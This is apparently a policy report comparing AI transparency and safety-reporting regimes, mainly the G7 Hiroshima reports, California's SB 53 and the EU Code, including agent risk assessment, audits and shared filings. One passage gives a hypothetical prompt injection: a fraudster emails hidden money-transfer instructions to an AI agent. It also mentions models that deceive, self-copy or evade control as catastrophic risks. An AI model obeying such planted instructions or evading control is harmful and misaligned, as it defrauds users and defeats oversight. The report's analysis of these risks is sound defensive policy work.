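Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three capabilities the company tracks in its most powerful models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously. Microsoft may release models that pose low or medium risk in these areas with appropriate safeguards, but those that pose high or critical risk need further review and protection. If it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment until it can. The company also describes separate rules for sensitive uses, such as those that affect people's physical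 safety or human rights.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question with one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. It answers most of the other questions the same way.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer contains | Three tracked capabilities, four levels of risk and a condition for pausing | A reference to a web page |
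| What a reader can check | Whether the answer matches Microsoft's published safety framework, and whether later reports change it | What the web page contains now |
| What a reader cannot check from the report | How much help to an attacker counts as "significant", how Microsoft rated each model, and whether it has ever paused | What the page contained when Anthropic filed |

Anthropic's approach makes it especially hard to track a company over several years, because the company can change the linked page at any time. The OECD checks that links work but does not check the content of the linked pages.

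A company can file a thin Hiroshima report and still disclose a lot elsewhere. Anthropic's report refers to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to a detailed document on the model it had released that February. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks later that year and Anthropic's came first, although ranking the same companies by their Hiroshima reports would have put Anthropic near the bottom.

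OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) falls between the two. It reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. It also names METR and Apollo Research as outside assessors. Readers can check these claims against OpenAI's technical documents or with the assessors. But the figures measure only effort, and OpenAI's answer does not give the number of serious flaws the testers found.

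All three companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. These answers are easy to compare, but a reader cannot tell from them whether a company studies such reports every week or consulted one once. Version 2.0 partly addresses this by combining tick-boxes with written descriptions, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice and readers can see how each says it carries the practice out.

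### What companies say about AI agents

The clearest results from version 2.0 so far concern agents, which the new form covers directly. In December 2026 the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* analysed the 31 reports organisations submitted between June and September. Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have only a few internal research agents, while others have agentic features in thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research and healthcare.

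| Practice described in the report | Organisations | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ways of identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How risk management covers agents throughout their life | 16 | 62% |
| Assessment of the whole system around the model | 8 | 31% |

The practice in the last row, assessing the whole system, is the rarest of the three and may matter most for agents. Suppose a travel company tests a model in a chat window, finds that it refuses to help with fraud, and then gives it access to customers' emails and a payment system. A fraudster could send an email with hidden instructions to transfer money, and the chat test would not have shown whether the agent would obey them. An assessment of the whole system would include the agent's tools, data and memory, and the other software it can reach. Companies that do this describe methods such as reviewing a system's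 architecture and modeling how an attacker might move through it.

Cost does not seem to prevent organisations from considering an agent's tools and connections, because one of those that do has fewer than ten employees. It checks what each AI tool could access and do without human action.

These counts show what organisations chose to report. Some of the 18 that did not describe a system-level assessment may still do one, and the OECD has not checked that the other eight do. The totals also combine model developers with companies that only use agents, so they do not show how common the practice is among frontier developers.

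### Which risks companies leave out

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the Hiroshima reports at what the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risks. The researchers took the 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 types of AI risk. A language model made the first classification and people reviewed the results.

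Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way. The risks that companies did mention were mostly familiar ones:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% |
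| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | 2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts from a companion study. The experts considered concentration of power and dangerous capabilities among the most likely sources of severe harm by 2030. In 77% of cases where the experts judged a company's sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, the company did not mention that risk.

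This sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it in December 2025. It is therefore better evidence about large companies in general than about the developers most likely to file detailed Hiroshima reports. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it in public, or mention a risk and do nothing about it.

The study's findings on safeguards are still relevant to the Hiroshima process. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one safeguard, but they rarely connected it to a particular risk. A statement such as "We filter our model's output" could refer to hate speech, instructions for weapons or leaked personal data, and each needs a different test.

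Saeri and colleagues point out that version 2.0 leaves the same gap, because it has no question about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. The closest question is on thresholds, where the OECD invites organisations to give examples of situations in which their systems could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk". These examples are optional, so a company can describe its committees, tests and reviews in full without naming any risks.

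### Is flexibility worth the cost?

The main argument for flexible questions is that they let very different organisations take part. The first reports came from cloud providers, telephone companies, consultancies and a Korean school. Three of the 24 filers that Bogen and colleagues list had fewer than ten employees. Few of these organisations could have completed a form designed only for developers of frontier models.

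But some smaller companies found the freedom a burden, because they had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it. Participation also grew when the OECD made the form more structured. Version 1 attracted 20 reports in its first four months and version 2.0 attracted 31. The comparison is imperfect, since about half of the 31 had reported before and the OECD had collected pledges in advance, but it suggests that tick-boxes did not deter organisations. The evidence therefore supports varying the questions by an organisation's role more than it supports letting organisations choose how to answer them.

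Open-ended answers also weaken one incentive to take part. A company with strong safeguards gains little from a report if readers cannot see that a competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies with weaker safeguards may resist a format that exposes them, which may partly explain the objections to scoring that the Tokyo researchers encountered.

The other argument is that reporting improves a company's own practice, whatever readers learn from it. Bogen and colleagues describe how the process can help an organisation clarify responsibilities, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Participants also reported several internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In an article on the OECD's AI site, some participants said that even a modest report deserves praise rather than punishment, since criticism could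 discourage companies from publishing anything. Salesforce presents its participation as good for business in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

These benefits are plausible, especially for a small firm that has never written down who is allowed to stop a release. But the evidence comes mostly from organisations that chose to take part and from governments and institutions that promote the process. None of it shows that a company's products became safer. A stronger test would be to compare the reports of the 16 organisations that have filed under both versions, and ask each which practices it changed because of the first report. The new form makes that comparison harder, because an organisation may tick a new box for a safeguard it already had but wasn't previously asked about.

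## Could one report satisfy several regimes?

No single report satisfies all of these regimes today, but a developer can base most of its reports on one body of evidence. Some documents can also serve two regimes, such as a safety framework published for both California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments. Nothing in the EU Code, SB 53 or the Hiroshima process lets one authority simply adopt another's conclusion that a developer has managed its risks well enough.

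### Three meanings of "one report"

| What the regimes share | Example | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A developer uses the same cyber test results in its EU, Californian and Hiroshima documents | Possible now, with editing for each reader |
| A document | A developer publishes one framework for California and for the Seoul commitments | Possible for a few documents, mostly public ones |
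| A finding | The AI Office concludes that a model's security is adequate, and California accepts this without its own review | Does not exist between these regimes |

A company can reuse its own evidence across regimes without anyone's permission. If it wants to use the same document for several authorities, the document has to meet each one's rules on content and publication. It is much harder for one authority to rely on another's finding, because it has to trust the other's staff and methods, and the two may be applying different legal tests.

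### The documents one developer must write

Suppose an American developer with a yearly revenue of $2 billion launches a model in California and the EU. Training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both compute thresholds. The developer has signed the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, works to the NIST framework and wants to file a Hiroshima report. If it starts with its EU file, it needs nine documents:

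| Document | Needed for | Reader | New, adapted or copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | EU Code | AI Office | New |
| Safety and Security Model Report | EU Code | AI Office | New for each model, apart from methods that stay the same |
| Model documentation | AI Act and EU Code | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request | New |
| Copyright policy | AI Act and EU Code | AI Office, if it asks | New |
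| Summary of training content | AI Act | Public | New, on the AI Office's template |
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53 and Seoul commitments | Public | Adapted from the EU safety framework |
| Transparency report | SB 53 and action 3 of the Hiroshima Code | Public | Basic facts copied; test results adapted |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Adapted from the EU risk assessment |
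| Hiroshima report | OECD | Public | Policies copied, procedures adapted, some answers new |

NIST requires no filing, but the developer can use its records from that framework to prepare reports for the others. After a serious incident, the developer may also have to report separately to the AI Office and to California, with different forms and deadlines.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the two Californian publications. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and dangers from using a model inside the company. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. That description could mention the NIST framework and the Hiroshima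 Code, although neither would count as proof of compliance.

To meet the Seoul commitments, the developer has to add a process for halting. SB 53 requires it to explain its thresholds and how it applies safeguards, but does not require it to promise to withhold a model whose risks it cannot reduce.

The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It contains basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may publish all this in a larger document, such as a model card. That card can also serve as the transparency report under action 3 of the Hiroshima Code if the developer adds the model's limitations and its wider risks to society.

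Now suppose outside testers find that the model completes six of ten simulated break-ins without safeguards and one of ten with them. The developer can use this result in four places:

- **EU Model Report:** the full results with sample inputs and outputs, and the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Californian transparency report:** a summary of the assessment, its result and the testers' role.
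- **Californian internal-use summary:** what the result implies for the developer's own staff and agents, who may use the version without safeguards.
- **Hiroshima report:** a ticked box for independent red-teaming, with a description of how the company commissions such tests. The two scores are optional.

The tests happen once, but someone still has to write four passages and make sure they agree.

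### What limits copying

The regimes have different rules on withholding information. The developer can withhold information from the AI Office's copy of the Model Report only where national security law requires it. In its Californian publications, it may also remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential data, and they do not have to mark the omissions. A passage that is complete enough for the AI Office may therefore need one edit for California and another for the OECD.

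The documents also differ in subject. The Model Report and the transparency report concern a particular model, while most Hiroshima reports describe company-wide practice. Even two company-wide frameworks can cover different risks. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the model could contribute to mass casualties or huge damage by giving expert help with weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. This definition would normally exclude a campaign to manipulate voters, but the EU Code includes harmful manipulation among its four specified risks.

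A large developer that breaks its own framework in California risks a fine, so copying the EU chapter on manipulation into that framework could expose it to fines over more commitments. The developer could argue that the law covers only the parts about catastrophic risk, but its lawyers would probably prefer to leave the chapter out. For the same reason, they may shorten detailed EU procedures before publishing them in California.

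Timing causes less trouble, but it can leave readers with contradictory accounts. Suppose the developer files its Hiroshima report in January, launches a model in March and materially changes its safety framework in June. California requires the developer to publish a transparency report by the March launch, and to publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days of the June change. The Hiroshima report can normally stay unchanged until the following January. Someone who compares the documents in autumn may find two different thresholds, each correct when the developer wrote it. A date beside each reused passage would make the reason for the difference clear.

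A false statement has different consequences in different documents. Suppose the developer writes that "outside experts test every frontier model for cyber risks before release", but skips this for one model:

| Where the sentence appears | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima report | Removal from the OECD's list |
| Californian framework | A civil penalty, because the developer did not follow its framework |
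| Reply to a request from the European Commission | A fine under the AI Act |

California may also be able to act on the sentence in the Hiroshima report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and its wording does not limit the ban to documents the law requires. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A voluntary report to the OECD can therefore carry legal risk for large frontier developers, even though the OECD does not check its substance.

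### Why EU evidence is easier to reuse

A company can turn detailed evidence into a general description by leaving things out, but going the other way takes new work. If the EU file contains a test protocol, scores and the testers' qualifications, an employee can use it to write two paragraphs on external testing for the OECD in an afternoon. A company that has only those two paragraphs may need months to hire evaluators, run the tests and justify its risk tiers to the AI Office.

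Ségerie and Salter argue for reuse in this direction in their OECD article. They also point out that a Hiroshima report lets EU companies compare their practices with their peers' and show them to a wider audience, such as customers, who cannot read a confidential Model Report. CeSIA's figures on overlapping questions support starting from the EU file, though they do not measure the time saved.

Some Hiroshima answers still need new material, mainly those on safety research, digital literacy and the use of AI for global challenges. The company also has to check that its public answers do not reveal a weakness an attacker could use. Bogen and colleagues stress that internal documentation, which helps staff find and reduce risks, is a separate activity from public disclosure, which lets outsiders compare companies.

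They also advise companies to answer within the OECD form instead of linking to other pages, even if this means copying text. The developer in the example could paste the relevant parts of its Californian model card into its Hiroshima report. That text is already public, so it needs less editing than the EU file.

### What reporting companies want

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses in the EU, the United States and Japan, wants regulators to go further than shared evidence. In an article on the OECD's site, it says a multinational client must prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction even when the agent and its safeguards are identical. It hopes the Hiroshima process will let a company's safety commitments in San Francisco "carry weight in Tokyo and Brussels". Salesforce would benefit if customers could adopt its products with less paperwork, and it contributed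 to version 2.0 of the questionnaire.

The complaint is plausible, but the article gives no figures for the cost. One of its examples shows why a common form would help only partly. A global bank uses AI agents and, according to Salesforce, must explain their reasoning in the EU, test for discriminatory effects in the United States and apply a separate set of principles in Singapore. The bank could describe these different tasks in one report, but it would still have to do each one.

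Salesforce also compares the Hiroshima process with the payment card industry's security standard, which lets shops in many countries follow one set of rules. Card companies enforce that standard through contracts, and large merchants need a formal assessment. The Hiroshima process has neither feature, so the comparison is also an argument for checking Hiroshima reports.

Some companies already present their compliance with several frameworks in one place. Bogen and colleagues found smaller developers whose Hiroshima reports read like audits and explicitly cited multiple standards. These firms used the breadth of their compliance as a selling point. Such a report can help a customer find the right certificate or policy, but listing a standard does not show that the company meets it.

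### Where one authority can accept another's rules

SB 53 contains a limited route to recognition, for incident reports only. It works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
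2. A developer tells the Office that it intends to comply with the federal rule instead.
3. California treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law.

The federal rule does not have to require developers to send reports to California, so a developer could file just once, with the federal government. Federal guidance also qualifies, so even a voluntary NIST document could in principle be enough if it contained suitable reporting standards. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's filing page, links to a confidential portal for incidents and internal-use summaries and lists no federal substitute.

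The route does not cover the framework or the transparency report, and California cannot use it to designate foreign rules. An EU incident report would therefore not count, even though the EU Code has shorter deadlines and a wider definition of an incident. The clause also lets California accept an equivalent rule, but does not oblige it to agree with a federal agency's finding that a developer reported properly.

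SB 53 has no similar clause for other states. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. A developer can reuse much of the same text in all three states, but a filing in New York does not replace the one SB 53 requires in California.

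Definitions of a frontier model may converge sooner than filings do. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes. The legislature would still have to make any change.

The EU accepts outside findings in some parts of the AI Act. A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act can create a presumption that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only those that the certificate covers. Fabiano calls this presumption "bounded" and notes that other EU product laws use the same certification framework differently. Article 39 also allows assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones. General-purpose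 models do not go through this kind of certification, so neither provision helps the developer in the example.

For the Hiroshima Code, procurement is a more realistic route than legal recognition. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers count a meaningful Hiroshima report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. The 57 countries in the Hiroshima process's Friends Group could do this without changing their AI laws. It would also strengthen the incentive to report, which is weak, since fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the questionnaire had filed by the time of the study. A buyer might reward a company for a well-written report even if the company's safeguards are poor, but could reduce this risk by asking for the evidence behind two or three answers.

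Closer cooperation between regulators has support, but little of it is set out in law so far. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) urged the AI Office to share what it had learned from drafting the EU Code with the OECD and the international network of AI safety institutes, and proposed existing forums of online safety regulators as a model. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk. A joint testing body could eventually produce findings that several authorities accept, but the call for one does not change what developers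 must file now.

### A common core with annexes

Bogen and colleagues propose a Hiroshima report with a stable core, based on the Hiroshima principles, and modules that the OECD can update. They also suggest plain summaries for general readers and technical annexes for experts. Their proposal concerns the Hiroshima report alone. Extended to the developer in the example, it might look like this:

| Part | Contents | Reader |
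|---|---|---|
| Core | Who is responsible for risk, how the company assesses it, outline of security, incident procedure | Public |
| EU annex | Risk tiers, full test results, reasons for release | AI Office |
| Californian public annex | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, reasons for redactions | Public |
| Californian confidential annex | Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
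| Hiroshima annex | Safety research, digital literacy, marking of AI content | Public |

The copyright policy, the training summary and the model documentation would remain separate, because the EU has specific rules for each.

The saving would be modest. Suppose the nine documents together run to 400 pages, and four of them include the same 20-page account of governance. Writing it once would save 60 pages, or 15%. It would save a smaller share of the work, since most of the effort goes into the tests and risk assessments in the annexes. The greater benefit may be consistency, because the OECD and the AI Office would receive the same account of, for example, who in the company decides on releases.

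A common core also has drawbacks. If the company changes its release procedure, it may have to give the AI Office a new version and publish a justification in California. Lawyers may also make the core vaguer because they know every sentence will appear in several legal settings. The company can limit this by keeping precise commitments in the annexes, but the core is then less useful to someone who reads nothing else.

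Companies can organise their files this way now. Governments would have to act only if they wanted every authority to accept the same core. The OECD is a natural choice to draft it because it already runs the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues also suggest updating reports after major events, such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident, instead of on a fixed yearly cycle. That would bring the timing of Hiroshima reports closer to that of the EU and Californian documents.

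### Who checks what the company says

The most serious objection to a single filing is that it would spread any false claim to every regime that used it, and many of its statements would be a company's own account of itself. In their open letter to the European Council of November 2026, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised the same problem about EU law. According to Uuk, they and their supporters, who include two members of the European Parliament and the researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like training compute and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to use its full powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market.

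CeSIA helped write the letter and also produced the mapping that encourages companies to reuse EU evidence. The two positions are compatible because reuse reduces the time spent on writing, and some of the time saved could go into checking.

A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not require them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the state lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they know most about their technology, while public bodies gain powers to verify that evidence. But it also says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluations.

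Newer Californian measures address part of this gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors and another that sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, among other measures. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

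The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for requiring disclosure before regulators agree on technical standards, but a weaker one for leaving the disclosures unchecked. An auditor can test whether a company did what it described without prescribing what it should have done.

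Audits may also be the part of the work most worth sharing. An outside team that spends two months testing how well a developer protects its model weights could give the same report to the AI Office and California, and the developer could summarise it for the OECD. Each authority would need to know which model and systems the team examined, what access it had and who paid it, and would need the right to ask further questions. As a first step that requires no new law, Bogen and colleagues recommend that a Hiroshima report state which parts an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when the checks took place and what they found.

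If an audit team overlooks a way to steal a model's weights, every authority that relies on its report will overlook it too. Two teams working separately would cost more but might catch each other's mistakes. Regulators could reasonably share audits of routine controls, such as staff access to weights, and still order their own tests for the most dangerous capabilities.
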